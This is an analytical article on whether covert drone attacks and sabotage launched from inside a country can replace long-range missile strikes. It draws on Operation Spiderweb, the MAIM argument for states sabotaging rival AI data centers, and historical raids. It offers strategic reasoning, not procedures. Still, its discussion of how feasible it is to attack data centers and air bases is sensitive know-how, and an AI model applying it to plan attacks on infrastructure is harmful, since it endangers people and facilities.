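# Covert drone attack and sabotage from inside a country as a substitute for long-range strikes

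## What an attack from inside is, and what it would replace

States have usually attacked distant targets with missiles and bombers. Both must cross the border and get past the defender's radars, fighters and interceptors. Few states have enough missiles or bombers, or ones with enough range, to strike deep inside a large country. A government that has them may still not want to use them, because radar and satellites show where a missile came from. Almost every missile that can cross an ocean also carries a nuclear warhead, so the defender would have minutes to decide whether an incoming one was nuclear.

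An attacker can avoid striking across a border by launching from inside the target country. On June 1, 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service struck a bomber base in Siberia with small drones that took off inside Russia. The base was more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine and, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, supposedly far out of Ukrainian reach. Other valuable fixed targets, including AI data centers, lie just as deep inside large countries. Data centers matter here because, according to a body of strategic writing since 2025, rival powers will want the means to stop one another's AI projects by force.

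### Inside and long-range, clandestine and covert

In an attack from inside, the weapons or personnel are already in the target country when the attack begins. In a long-range strike, missiles, aircraft or drones must cross the target country's border and air defenses. The distinction depends on crossing the border, not on the type of weapon. Flying a one-way drone across the border to a refinery a thousand kilometers away is a long-range strike, while launching a quadcopter at the same refinery from just down the road is an attack from inside.

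Everyday English treats "covert" and "clandestine" as synonyms, but Pasquale and Johnson (2019), in *Covert Action as an Intelligence Subcomponent of the Information Instrument*, use "covert" for concealing the actor and "clandestine" for concealing the action. The CIA-led coup in Iran in 1953, one of the historical cases that DeVine (2022) lists for the US Congress in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, was covert. Anyone in Tehran could see that the government had fallen, but who had arranged it was secret. Spiderweb was clandestine, because Ukraine hid the preparations, then released footage of the strikes and took the credit.

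An attack from inside has to be clandestine at least until it starts, since a defender who learns of it will stop it. The sponsor can choose whether to make it covert as well, but events can overturn that choice. Leon Panetta, then CIA director, has said that he commanded the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden as a covert operation, yet the United States acknowledged it. Pasquale and Johnson find it unclear whether Washington had meant to acknowledge it, because a helicopter crashed in the compound, and without that wreck the team might have left no trace of who had sent it. DeVine notes that William Colby, an earlier CIA director, thought it wise to assume that the American role in any covert action would become known sooner or later. Deniability here means the sponsor's ability to deny responsibility without public evidence refuting the denial. Attribution means a finding, by a government or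 by the public, of who was responsible.

### Commandos, local agents and drones placed in advance

The bin Laden raid is also the best-known case of commandos entering a country for one task. It only partly fits the definition, because the team flew in from Afghanistan and had to get past Pakistan's air defenses much as a bomber would. A team that slips in beforehand and waits is a clearer example. Pasquale and Johnson retell press and memoir accounts, whose accuracy they do not vouch for, of a CIA team that entered northern Iraq in July 2002 to hunt terrorists. Headquarters withheld the support it needed for an offensive, and the team instead gathered intelligence and destroyed infrastructure ahead of the American invasion. Trained people bring skill and judgment, but if the defender catches them, they are among the most incriminating evidence a sponsor could leave behind.

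Locally recruited agents don't have to cross a border. Oscar Delaney, who has reviewed the literature on AI deterrence, gives the example of China secretly hiring American criminals to sabotage data centers. But recruits may not do the job, or may not do it at the planned time. The American record in Iraq is discouraging. In March 1995 Ahmed Chalabi, an exile with CIA backing, launched a revolt against Saddam Hussein although a CIA officer had warned him that the plot had leaked. The tribal leaders he had bribed stayed at home, and most of his surviving men deserted. Before the 2003 war the CIA reportedly trained an Iraqi group called the Scorpions for sabotage and raids. Accounts differ on whether the war ended too soon for them to matter or they lacked the skill. Sabotaging one building is very different from staging an uprising, so these cases are useful mainly as evidence about the reliability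 of recruits.

Placing drones in advance is a new version of an old practice. In 1990 the US Senate's intelligence committee counted caching weapons inside a target country as "routine" support, provided that Washington meant to acknowledge the wider military operation. Recruiting foreign nationals to help, as DeVine records, required a written finding by the president, because the risk to the United States had by then become a policy question of its own. By that reasoning people are a bigger commitment than hardware, and drones let an attacker rely more on hardware, since nobody needs to be near the target when the attack begins. Launching close to the target avoids the flight across the border but sacrifices most of the explosive. A short-range drone carries a few kilograms over a few kilometers, while a long-range attack drone carries a much heavier warhead hundreds of kilometers or more.

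### What "substitute" has to mean

An attack from inside a country is a substitute for a long-range strike if it does the same job alone, and a complement if it makes the strike easier, as when a sabotage team disables a radar an hour before the bombers arrive. Much of what gets called a replacement for air power is a complement, so it helps to decide beforehand what a replacement would have to do. Five tests cover most of these requirements.

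| Test | What an attack from inside would have to show | What a missile force offers |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | It can get to this target, wherever in the country that is | Any fixed point within range, less the missiles that defenses shoot down |
| Damage | It can do enough harm to set the target back for a useful time | Warheads that often weigh hundreds of kilograms, and more missiles if one is too few |
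| Readiness at a chosen time | It can go when the leadership gives the order, perhaps years after the preparations | Launch at short notice from home soil, for as long as the owner keeps up the force |
| Repetition | It can happen again, against a defender who now expects it | Further salvos until the stock runs out |
| Control over who is blamed | The sponsor can hide its role, or claim it, as it prefers | Almost no chance to hide, and almost no doubt about who fired |

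An attack from inside a country is limited by access rather than distance. A missile can hit any point within its range, but people and hidden weapons need a way in to each particular place. Spiderweb can therefore make reach look easier to replace than it is.

The value of damaging an AI program is the delay it causes. A burned-out data hall helps the attacker only until the rival can rebuild it or do the same work elsewhere.

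An attack prepared inside another country is harder to keep ready than a missile, and this difference gets less attention than it should. A government will want to strike when negotiations collapse or a rival's project passes some point, and neither comes with much notice. It can leave missiles in their silos for twenty years behind its own guards. Weapons or agents on foreign soil have to wait where foreign police operate, and each further month raises the chance that someone finds the preparations before the attack. An operation that must go ahead within weeks of being ready can still be very destructive, but it cannot serve as a standing threat the way a missile in a silo does.

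*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on how states might manage advanced AI, lists "Is repeated sabotage viable?" among its open questions. The question matters because owners rebuild, so a single attack only delays them, and it also shows the defender what to look for.

The last test is the only one on which a missile force does badly, at least for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, so an attack from inside could in principle be the better tool there. But control over attribution requires more than secrecy. A sponsor may want to deny an attack this year and have a similar one recognized as its warning the next, and it will not want to be blamed for a fire that a third party set.

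How many of the five tests an attack must pass depends on its purpose. A surprise attack to gain time in a crisis needs reach, damage and a date the attacker chooses. Deterrence requires more. According to the same research agenda, it rests on a credible ability to carry out the threat and the will to follow through. A state has a weak claim to that ability if its rival thinks it can carry out such an attack only once.

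### AI data centers as targets

An AI data center is a building or campus that holds many thousands of specialized chips and the power and cooling equipment they need. Developers use the chips to train models, which learn from huge quantities of data over weeks or months, and then to run the finished models for users and for further research. The capacity available for this work is usually called compute.

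The sites are very large. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, will cost $32 billion, take up more land than 450 soccer fields and need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such projects from satellite images and permits. The largest site in operation as of November 2026 was New Carlisle, which Amazon and Anthropic use, at about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Most sites are smaller, and the 99 in a wider Epoch AI set range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts this year's spending on compute by the biggest American technology companies at some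 $670 billion, or about 2 percent of US GDP.

A gigawatt campus is a valuable target because it concentrates billions of dollars of equipment at a fixed address and can't be hidden. But a single campus is only a small part of a country's capacity. The 13 large American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* together held only about 15 percent of the AI compute that customers worldwide had received by late 2025.

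A rival might want to stop an AI data center for reasons that apply to any important infrastructure, such as disrupting an economy, sending a political signal or inflicting losses. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) mentions all of these and adds a reason particular to AI. One facility holds so much value that losing the use of it could quickly put the owner at a strategic disadvantage. That value includes chips, proprietary software, training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Copies of the weights and data may exist elsewhere, so physical destruction is more likely to eliminate the capacity to train and run models than the models themselves.

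### The MAIM argument

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) makes the fullest case that states will attack such places. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the condition they describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Mutual Assured Destruction of the nuclear age. The argument goes roughly as follows, with detail that Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) added that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

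1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could invent and field new weapons faster than anyone could answer them. It might even undo nuclear deterrence. If instead it lost control of the system, every other state would be in danger as well.
2. The likeliest route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human researchers involved. A small lead could then grow very fast.
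3. Rivals cannot rely on a promise that the winner will be peaceful, so they will see the project as a threat to their survival.
4. They are able to disrupt it. Frontier AI depends on expensive hardware in large, hot buildings that are hard to put underground, on fragile supply chains and on companies with lax security. Fixing all of this would take time and would cost a developer ground in the race.
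5. They will therefore threaten sabotage, and carry it out if they must. Each government, expecting as much, will hold back from a bid for sole control.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney notes that the original paper draws two conclusions from this, which replies have often confused. The first is a forecast that no state will build superintelligence alone, because others would sabotage the attempt. The second is advice that governments should try to keep this standoff stable, since it is the safest path available. The paper advises them to agree on escalation ladders, verify what each side is doing, and hold back from hardening AI projects against sabotage where a rival could see that as a drastic step. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes the resulting balance as narrow, because security at the leading projects must be good enough to keep the technology from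 non-state groups, yet poor enough for rival governments to observe and interfere.

Delaney also restates the forecast as three claims, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads in AI and China is tempted to sabotage it. The claims are that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops advanced AI, that it will act on that fear, and that Washington will then back down rather than risk a world war. He counts the second claim as true only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months, which is a usable if somewhat arbitrary measure of damage. He adds that the roles could change, and that Russia may have more reason than China to resort to sabotage because it has less hope of competing.

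The threatened actions range from covert interference with a training run to the open destruction of infrastructure. Delaney lists possible attacks in rising order of severity: cyberattacks, unattributed sabotage of data centers, frequent assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes, and nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the continent. He expects China's willingness to fall steeply as the severity rises. Sabotage from inside the country is the mildest physical attack on the list, two places below the missile strike it might replace. The list doesn't include attacks from inside that the sponsor openly claims, as Ukraine claimed Spiderweb, but these would presumably fall between unattributed sabotage and missile strikes.

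Critics doubt that threats of this kind would be credible or would stay limited. Hendrycks and Khoja answer some of them by distinguishing MAIM from nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of breaking the dangerous project before it is finished. In their view, MAIM therefore depends on neither retaliation nor attribution, because a developer who expects sabotage has reason to hesitate whoever the saboteur is. But they also want governments to use early, limited sabotage to tell another government that it has crossed a line. A state could break a project anonymously if it could do enough damage and keep doing it, but a warning requires the other side to know who sent it.

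## Operation Spiderweb and what it achieved

Russia launches many of its cruise missiles at Ukraine from heavy bombers, which fire from deep inside Russian airspace and land at bases far from the front. Operation Spiderweb was Ukraine's attempt to destroy those bombers on the ground. The Tu-95MS, a propeller-driven Cold War bomber, and the faster Tu-160 both launch the Kh-101, a cruise missile with a 400-kilogram warhead. The Tu-22M3 has a shorter range and carries heavier, Soviet-designed missiles meant for attacking aircraft carriers. All three types can also carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine also targeted the A-50, a radar plane that detects hostile aircraft.

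### The attack of June 1, 2025

The Security Service of Ukraine, or SBU, spent about 18 months preparing. Trucks carried small attack drones, each with a payload of about three kilograms, toward five air bases. The Russian drivers apparently did not know what they were carrying, and the organizers had left Russia by then, according to Ukrainian officials. On June 1, as Russian and Ukrainian delegations were about to meet for peace talks in Istanbul, the drones took off from the trucks at nearly the same time. The SBU says there were 117 drones, a figure it repeated a year later in Censor.NET's *Anniversary of the "Spider's Web" special operation* (2026).

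The governor of Irkutsk, in Siberia, confirmed the same day that the drones there had come from a truck, according to TRT World's *Over 40 Russian strategic bomber jets hit in 'large-scale' Ukrainian attack*. Russia's defense ministry admitted that aircraft had caught fire in the Irkutsk and Murmansk regions but said the attacks on the other three bases had failed, according to CBS News' *Aftermath of Ukraine drone strike on Russian bombers seen in satellite photos* (2025). The ministry's account of those three bases is close to what satellite images show.

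The table mostly follows *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), in which the defense intelligence company Janes compared drone video with satellite images from before and after the attack.

| Base | Location | Aircraft destroyed | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belaya | Irkutsk region, Siberia, about 4,300 km from Ukraine | Three Tu-95MS, four Tu-22M3 | Some analysts count a fourth Tu-95MS |
| Olenya | Murmansk region, in the Arctic, nearly 2,000 km from Ukraine | Four Tu-95MS, one An-12 transport | Possible damage to two Tu-22M3s |
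| Ivanovo | Central Russia | None confirmed | Drones struck two A-50s of doubtful condition |
| Dyagilevo | Ryazan region, central Russia | None confirmed | No damage visible from space |
| Ukrainka | Amur region, near the Chinese border | None | The truck burned on the way |

The two A-50s at Ivanovo may have been derelict. TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025) notes that their radar domes were weathered, that at least one plane did not have all its engines, and that working A-50s usually operate from bases nearer Ukraine. Africk's *Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers avoided decoy aircraft* also describes the two planes as non-operational.

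The evidence conflicts on whether the drones damaged aircraft at Dyagilevo air base. TWZ saw no obvious damage in a high-resolution image taken the day after the attack. But the SBU later released video of drones striking several Tu-22M3s there, according to *Operation Spiderweb*, a report by the independent Russian news outlet The Insider. The report suggests that the drones may have failed to explode or done damage too slight for satellites to detect. Nobody has shown that Russia lost an aircraft at the base in the operation.

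All the confirmed losses came from two of the five bases targeted. That was enough for Ukraine because the bombers were spread across several airfields and it could hit whichever ones it reached. The result is less encouraging for an attacker that needs to hit one particular building, although five attempts on a single day are too few to estimate the odds of success.

### Why the damage counts differ

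The SBU said it had hit 41 aircraft. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said half of them were beyond repair, according to Komersant's *US denies Ukraine's figures on downed Russian planes*. Two US officials gave much lower numbers in Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025), while a senior NATO official gave a number of hits close to Ukraine's in Meduza's *Ukraine's 'Spiderweb' operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft, destroying at least 10–13* (2025). Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, denied that any aircraft had been destroyed and promised that Russia would restore the damaged ones (Reuters, 2025). Independent analysts, several of them Ukrainian groups working from public images, gave estimates in between.

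| Who counted | Evidence | Hit or damaged | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBU | Its own reporting | 41 | About half, according to Zelenskyy |
| NATO official, in Meduza | Western intelligence | 40 | At least 10 to 13 |
| US officials, to Reuters | US assessment | Up to 20 | About 10 |
| CyberBoroshno, in The Insider | Drone video | 22, perhaps 23 | No figure |
| Janes | Video and satellite images | 22, of which 8 only possibly | 12 |
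| Dnipro Osint, in The Insider | Satellite images | No separate figure | 15, including critically damaged |
| Russian government, in Reuters | Its own statement | No number given | None |

Much of the gap between the estimates depends on whether they count aircraft hit or aircraft destroyed. The American and NATO officials nearly agree on how many aircraft the drones destroyed, though their counts of aircraft hit differ by a factor of two. Janes' total of 22 also falls to 12 without the two damaged aircraft and eight possibly damaged ones.

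Video and satellite images also miss different things. A drone's camera can show that it reached an aircraft, but the picture ends there, so viewers cannot tell whether the drone exploded. TWZ noticed several drones in the SBU's video that landed on their targets and may never have exploded. Satellite images readily show burned-out airframes and scorched concrete but can miss shrapnel holes in a fuselage. Counts from video therefore tend to be too high, and counts from satellite images too low. Even so, the highest independent count of aircraft under attack in the SBU's video is 25, by the Ukrainian group DeepState, which is still short of 41.

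Cloud delayed the first clear images, which gave Russia time to clean up. By June 4, crews at Olenya had removed one wreck. At Belaya, one Tu-95 showed burn marks right after the attack but looked intact in images from the following days. Some analysts concluded that Russia had cleaned it up or parked another aircraft in its place, and they count it among the losses. Some of the remaining difference between counts comes from which aircraft each one includes. Dnipro Osint's count of 15, for example, includes a fourth Tu-95 at Belaya and an A-50 at Ivanovo that others leave out.

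Careful counts agree that the attack destroyed seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and one An-12 transport. Janes reported that total within two weeks, and *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) gave the same one that summer. Almost a year after the attack, the yearly survey *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) still counted the same 11 bombers as destroyed. Nobody has found evidence that the drones destroyed a Tu-160, although the SBU lists that type among its hits. Russia may be able to repair some of the damaged aircraft, as Ryabkov promised, but probably not those that burned down to the tarmac.

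### What share of the bomber force Russia lost

Published estimates of the share of Russia's strategic aviation that was hit range from nearly 10 percent to 34 percent. The SBU gives the higher figure, as a share of Russia's strategic cruise missile carriers. Its count of 41 includes every aircraft it says it hit, even A-50s, which carry no missiles. OSW, a Polish research institute that studies Russia and its neighbors, gives the lower figure in *Ukraine deals blow to Russian strategic aviation. Day 1196 of the war*. It counts 12 bombers visibly destroyed or damaged, which it equates to nearly 10 percent of the striking power of Russia's long-range aviation. If that percentage is treated as a simple share of aircraft, both estimates imply a fleet of about 120, so they differ mainly in which aircraft they count as hit. The German general Christian Freuding, who coordinates Berlin's military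 aid to Kyiv, also put the share at 10 percent of the long-range bomber fleet, according to StratNews Global.

Three months after the attack, The Insider's *Caught in the "Spiderweb"* (2025) estimated that 12 to 14 bombers were out of service, at least temporarily. That is up to 15 percent of Russia's known bombers. The Insider puts the loss at about 20 percent of the combat-ready Tu-95MS and Tu-22M3 aircraft, because many Russian bombers cannot fly on a given day and most of the drones seem to have struck ones that could. This estimate implies a usable force of 60 or 70.

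The number of combat-ready aircraft is a better guide to how many missiles Russia can still launch, but it is also harder to establish. OSW thinks that only the four Tu-95s lost at Olenya were fully operational and taking part in the raids, and that those at Belaya were in mixed condition. TWZ thinks the Belaya losses were probably frontline aircraft too, because most were parked among active ones. The defense newsletter Trench Art claims that only ten or a dozen recently overhauled Tu-95s were flying the raids. If so, losing seven or eight would have crippled the Tu-95 force. But five Tu-95s flew in the first big raid after the attack, and bomber sorties then increased.

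Liang notes that before the attack the Federation of American Scientists estimated, with "significant uncertainty", that Russia had 52 Tu-95MS bombers in service. A loss of seven would be 13 percent of that fleet. According to Kyrychevskyi in *Russia's arsenal of medium-range ballistic missiles Oreshnik is beginning to look significant*, the 2026 edition of the yearly survey written by the federation's staff gives 45, seven fewer.

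### Why parked bombers suited small warheads

Three kilograms of explosive is very little for an airplane that weighs more than 100 tons, but it could start a fire, and the bombers carried enough fuel and weapons for that fire to destroy them. Several Tu-95s had Kh-101 missiles under their wings, ready for the next raid, and the size of the fireballs suggests full fuel tanks. Two A-50s at Ivanovo, which had probably not flown for a long time, offer a rough comparison. Drones landed on both, but no image has shown that either burned.

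Bombers are also easy to damage because they must be light enough to fly and so have no armor. Even fragments from a nearby explosion can harm them. Strong shelters would have made up for this, but the bombers stood in the open. Africk writes that Russia has begun building shelters only in recent years and has mostly put them at bases nearer the front. At the distant bases, it relied on simple decoys and on car tires laid across wings and fuselages to confuse the guidance of incoming weapons, but neither diverted the drones.

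The United States has the same weakness. In a retrospective a year after the operation, CEPA, a Washington research institute, noted that American tanker and radar planes had also been hit while parked in the open during the war with Iran.

The losses will have a lasting effect mainly because Russia cannot buy new bombers of the types it lost. The Tu-95MS and Tu-22M3 have been out of production for decades. The Tu-160 is being produced again, but slowly. Kristensen and colleagues report that the air force was due to receive four modernized Tu-160s in 2025 and had received two by early January 2026. Even if both had been new rather than rebuilt, Russia would need more than three years at two a year to make up for seven lost Tu-95s. The planned successor is even further off. In March 2026, the factory was still assembling a first prototype for ground tests.

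Few other targets have all these features at once. The same 117 drones would have achieved less against valuable targets that hold little fuel, sit behind thick walls or are still in production. The destruction at Belaya and Olenya therefore shows what small charges can do to loaded bombers, but it is a poor guide to their effect on buildings.

### What the operation cost

News accounts often compare drones costing about $2,000 each with $7 billion of damage, though neither figure is very reliable. At that price, 117 drones cost $234,000, so every dollar spent on them would have destroyed about $30,000 worth of aircraft. The Insider puts the price of a drone below $1,000, which would at least double the ratio.

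The $7 billion damage estimate is the SBU's own. CBS News could not confirm the extent of the damage, and Russia called Ukraine's estimates exaggerated. The SBU's figure averages about $170 million for each of 41 aircraft, which would put the 12 confirmed losses at about $2 billion. That total is also unreliable, because one of the 12 was an old transport and the Tu-95s probably date from the mid-1980s. Nobody makes or sells these bombers, so they have no real price, and their value to Russia lies in the missions they could still have flown.

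The $2,000 figure covers only the drone. It excludes 18 months of work by intelligence officers, the vehicles and premises in Russia, the journey across the border and the withdrawal of the people involved. It is also the price of a single drone, and with 12 aircraft destroyed, Ukraine used about ten drones for each.

Even if the whole operation cost $50 million and Russia lost aircraft worth only $1 billion, both deliberately harsh guesses, Ukraine would have destroyed $20 worth of aircraft for every dollar it spent. Spiderweb was a bargain on almost any assumption, but the low price of the drones is a misleading guide to how easily a state could repeat the operation. Ukraine can build another 117 drones quickly, but it would need longer to build another organization that can work inside Russia for a year and a half without being caught. OSW attributes Ukraine's success in avoiding detection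 partly to Russian security services that underestimated Ukraine and neglected bases they thought were out of reach.

### Russian missile attacks after June 2025

According to two early forecasts, the attack would do little to reduce Russian bombardment. OSW reasoned that Russia had dozens of bombers ready to fly, while a typical raid used between a few and a dozen, and occasionally more than 20. Freuding expected no immediate drop because Russia still had 90 percent of its bombers.

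In the first large raid after the operation, Russia sent only seven bombers, five Tu-95s and two Tu-160s, according to Ukrainian defense sources cited by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet. Each carried about five missiles on average. Bombers in earlier raids had often carried one to three, although 11 Tu-95s launched 77 missiles in one attack in August 2024, or seven each. UNITED24 Media takes the heavier loads as a sign of strain, but they also show that Russia had spare capacity. If bombers had been flying half empty, the number of aircraft was not what limited the number of missiles in a raid, and Russia could lose many bombers before it had to launch fewer missiles.

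The average number of drones and missiles launched at Ukraine rose from about 90 a day in January 2025 to 140 a day in August, according to The Insider. At least 95 percent were drones, so the total is a poor measure of bomber activity. But The Insider also found that after June 1, Russia fired more Kh-101 cruise missiles than before, and its Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers flew combat missions far more often.

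Kyiv Post relayed a report that credited Spiderweb with weakening Russian missile attacks. The article also repeats the claim that the drones destroyed or damaged 41 aircraft and says that video showed this, but independent counts of the video do not support that number. This is a reason to be cautious about the article, though it does not refute the report's missile figures. Even if attacks did decline for some months, Spiderweb may not have been the cause, since Russia often saves up missiles between raids.

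Later counts combine cruise missiles launched from bombers, ships and the ground, so they can show only whether the overall threat fell. CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* reports 74 cruise missiles in October 2025, up from 42 in October 2024. Monthly figures from Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation (KAS) rise to 120 around the end of 2025. The number then halved to 61 in January 2026, stood at 82 in June and jumped to 253 in July, the most since November 2024 (KAS, 2026). With swings this large, the choice of months can easily produce either a fall or a rise. The figures rule out a lasting collapse in Russia's supply of cruise missiles, but they cannot show how many more Russia might have fired with 11 extra bombers.

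The clearer effect was on where Russia bases its bombers. It moved many of them to the Far East, mainly to Ukrainka, the one base that Spiderweb's drones never reached. According to Kristensen and colleagues, satellite images show a large majority of the Tu-95s there since the attack, and Tu-160s have stopped using Belaya. 15min's *Rusija pirmą kartą į Tolimuosius Rytus perkėlė visus strateginius bombonešius*, a Lithuanian news report, says that Russia at one point gathered 47 strategic bombers at Ukrainka. Spiderweb may not be the only cause. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Strikes Put Russia's Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run* attributes the relocation to several Ukrainian strikes. Russia had also already moved bombers in August 2023, when a drone destroyed a Tu-22M3 at Soltsy air base and Russia sent the others from there to Olenya.

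Distance makes each mission more expensive. The bombers still launch their missiles from much the same airspace near Ukraine, so they have to cross most of Russia first, and they still stop at western bases to load weapons and fuel. The Insider estimates that a Tu-95 mission from Ukrainka takes about 23 hours in the air, compared with four or five before June 2025. At $20,000 an hour, an old estimate for the Tu-160, one sortie now costs about $460,000, up from $80,000 to $100,000.

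Wear on the bombers may matter more than money. Tu-95 engines reportedly have a limit of 200 flight hours a year on each aircraft, which eight or nine such missions would use up. An overhaul costs an estimated $50 million. The Insider found signs of trouble by September 2025, when one Tu-160 reportedly failed to release its missiles and another could not take off, but that claim comes from an anonymous channel, and two faults are too few to show a trend. The high missile count of July 2026 shows no sign that wear had stopped the attacks by then, though some of those missiles came from ships and ground launchers.

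Ukraine meanwhile relied more on weapons that cross the border. CEPA cites an estimate that it launched more than 2,000 missiles and drones at Russia in April 2026, a record.

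## When attacks from inside replaced long-range strikes and when they only helped them

Ukraine evidently did not think Spiderweb had replaced its long-range weapons, but one operation is weak evidence either way. Earlier and later campaigns are better tests because the attackers had different aims. Britain wanted to stop production at a factory in one case and wear down an air force in another, while Israel wanted to open the way for its own aircraft.

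### Heavy water at Vemork, 1943 to 1944

The Vemork plant in southern Norway produced heavy water, which German physicists wanted for a nuclear reactor. Germany had controlled the plant since it occupied Norway in 1940, and Britain wanted to cut off the supply. Allied bombers could reach Norway, but the cells that concentrated the heavy water were in the basement of a large concrete building, where bombs were unlikely to hit them.

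In February 1943 nine Norwegian commandos trained in Britain got into the building, blew up the cells and escaped without losing a man. About 500 kilograms of heavy water drained away. This was about as successful as a single act of sabotage can be, because a few people did a job that bombers were badly suited to and killed nobody.

The damage lasted only months. The Germans replaced the cells, and the plant was producing again by the summer. They also guarded it more heavily, and the Allies doubted that a second sabotage raid would work. In November 1943 about 140 American bombers attacked in daylight and dropped more than 700 bombs. Most missed, and the heavy water in the basement survived. But the Germans expected more bombing, so they gave up production at Vemork and prepared to ship the remaining stock to Germany. In February 1944 Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it across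 Lake Tinn. Norwegian civilians died in both the bombing and the sinking.

The bombers were far less accurate than the commandos but did more to end production because they could attack again, whereas the commandos had used up their best chance. Sinking the ferry had a lasting effect because the plant had stopped producing by then, so Germany could not replace the lost cargo, just as Russia could not replace the bombers it lost.

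Stopping the plant may not have delayed a German bomb by much, either. Historians generally think Germany was years away from one and that heavy water was only one of its difficulties. The Allies could not have known this at the time, and an attacker today would have similar trouble telling how much the damage had delayed a project.

### Raids on airfields

Small ground parties came closest to replacing bombers for a sustained period in the British raids on Axis airfields in North Africa. The raids aimed to weaken the German and Italian air forces facing the British army. From December 1941 the Long Range Desert Group, a reconnaissance force, drove men of the new Special Air Service to within walking distance of enemy airfields and collected them afterwards, according to the New Zealand war history *Episodes & Studies Volume 1*. Vick (1995), in *Snakes in the Eagle's Nest*, a RAND history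 of ground attacks on air bases, notes that the Special Air Service did well with teams of only three to five men.

In *Air Base Attacks and Defensive Counters*, Vick (2015) reports that British special forces destroyed or damaged 367 aircraft in North Africa between 1941 and 1943. By comparison, American pilots reported destroying more than 18,000 enemy aircraft on the ground in the Second World War, and Israel's air force destroyed 400 in the six-day war of June 1967. But because the two sides in North Africa were so evenly matched in the air, Vick credits the raids with a major contribution to the Royal Air Force's battle against the Luftwaffe. A patrol could replace a bombing raid on any given night, but over the whole campaign the patrols only helped the Royal Air Force, which still had to win its own battle.

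The raiders could repeat their attacks because the Axis was slow to respond. Luftwaffe units reported up their own chain of command rather than to Rommel, the theater commander, which made it harder to coordinate the defense of the airfields. The desert also let the raiders drive around the end of the front line and return home between attacks, so they did not have to live among hostile people. Their raids therefore fit the definition of an attack from inside only loosely, and an attacker who has to hide in a modern country for months cannot count on the same freedom to attack again.

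Vietnam is a stronger test in one respect, because the attackers had no air force that could do the job. North Vietnam never attacked American airfields from the air, but North Vietnamese and Viet Cong ground forces attacked American and South Vietnamese air bases almost 500 times, mostly with mortars and rockets, destroying 393 aircraft and damaging 1,185. At Bien Hoa in November 1964, Viet Cong mortars destroyed five B-57 bombers and damaged 15 more, putting a whole squadron out of action. American aircraft hit only 163 North Vietnamese aircraft on the ground between 1965 and 1972. The comparison favors the ground attackers because they had far more aircraft to aim at, but it shows that a side without bombers could still do heavy damage to an air force.

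The attacks hardly reduced the number of missions that air force flew. Vick explains that most attacks were small and that they fell on less than 2 percent of the days on which the main American bases could operate. Da Nang was attacked most often, but only 16 of its 95 attacks came within 48 hours of the previous one, so the base had time to recover. A large missile force can keep attacking a base without giving it that time. According to RAND work that Vick cites, 30 to 50 Chinese ballistic missiles per base would be enough to overwhelm the defenses, cover the open parking areas and crater the runways. Kadena, a major American base in Japan, could stay closed to fighters for at least a week. Small ground attacks have been good at destroying aircraft but poor at closing bases, and attackers who tried to capture an airfield or deny its use have typically needed a regiment.

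Vick's 1995 study counts 645 deliberate ground attacks on airfields in ten conflicts between 1940 and 1992. They destroyed or damaged more than 2,000 aircraft, but nearly all of these losses came from two campaigns, North Africa (367) and Vietnam (1,578). The main aim was to destroy aircraft or equipment in 384 attacks, to harass the defenders in 173, to stop them from using the airfield in 47 and to capture it in 41.

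Vick says that such attacks succeeded more often than people realize, but his headline figures count attacks and aircraft and give no success rate. The nearest substitute is the average number of aircraft per attack, which is about five if the 384 attacks aimed at aircraft and equipment caused all of the losses. The average for Vietnam is about three, and three-quarters of those aircraft were damaged rather than destroyed. An average doesn't show how many attacks hit nothing, and a few very successful attacks like the one at Bien Hoa could account for much of it.

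### Israel's attacks from inside Iran

Israel gave its people inside Iran a narrower role, supporting the air campaign it began against the country's nuclear and missile programs on June 13, 2025. Agents and drones already in place struck air defenses, which made flying safer for Israeli aircraft, and struck missile launchers, which limited Iran's ability to fire back. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had prepared for years, according to *How the Mossad contrived to attack Iran from within*, a summary by the Jewish news agency JNS of a Wall Street Journal investigation. JNS's *Revealed*, first published by the newspaper Israel Hayom, divides the operation into three parts. Commandos placed guided weapons near surface-to-air missile sites in central Iran, other teams attacked air defenses with weapons on mobile platforms, and drones from a hidden base struck missile launchers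 near Tehran.

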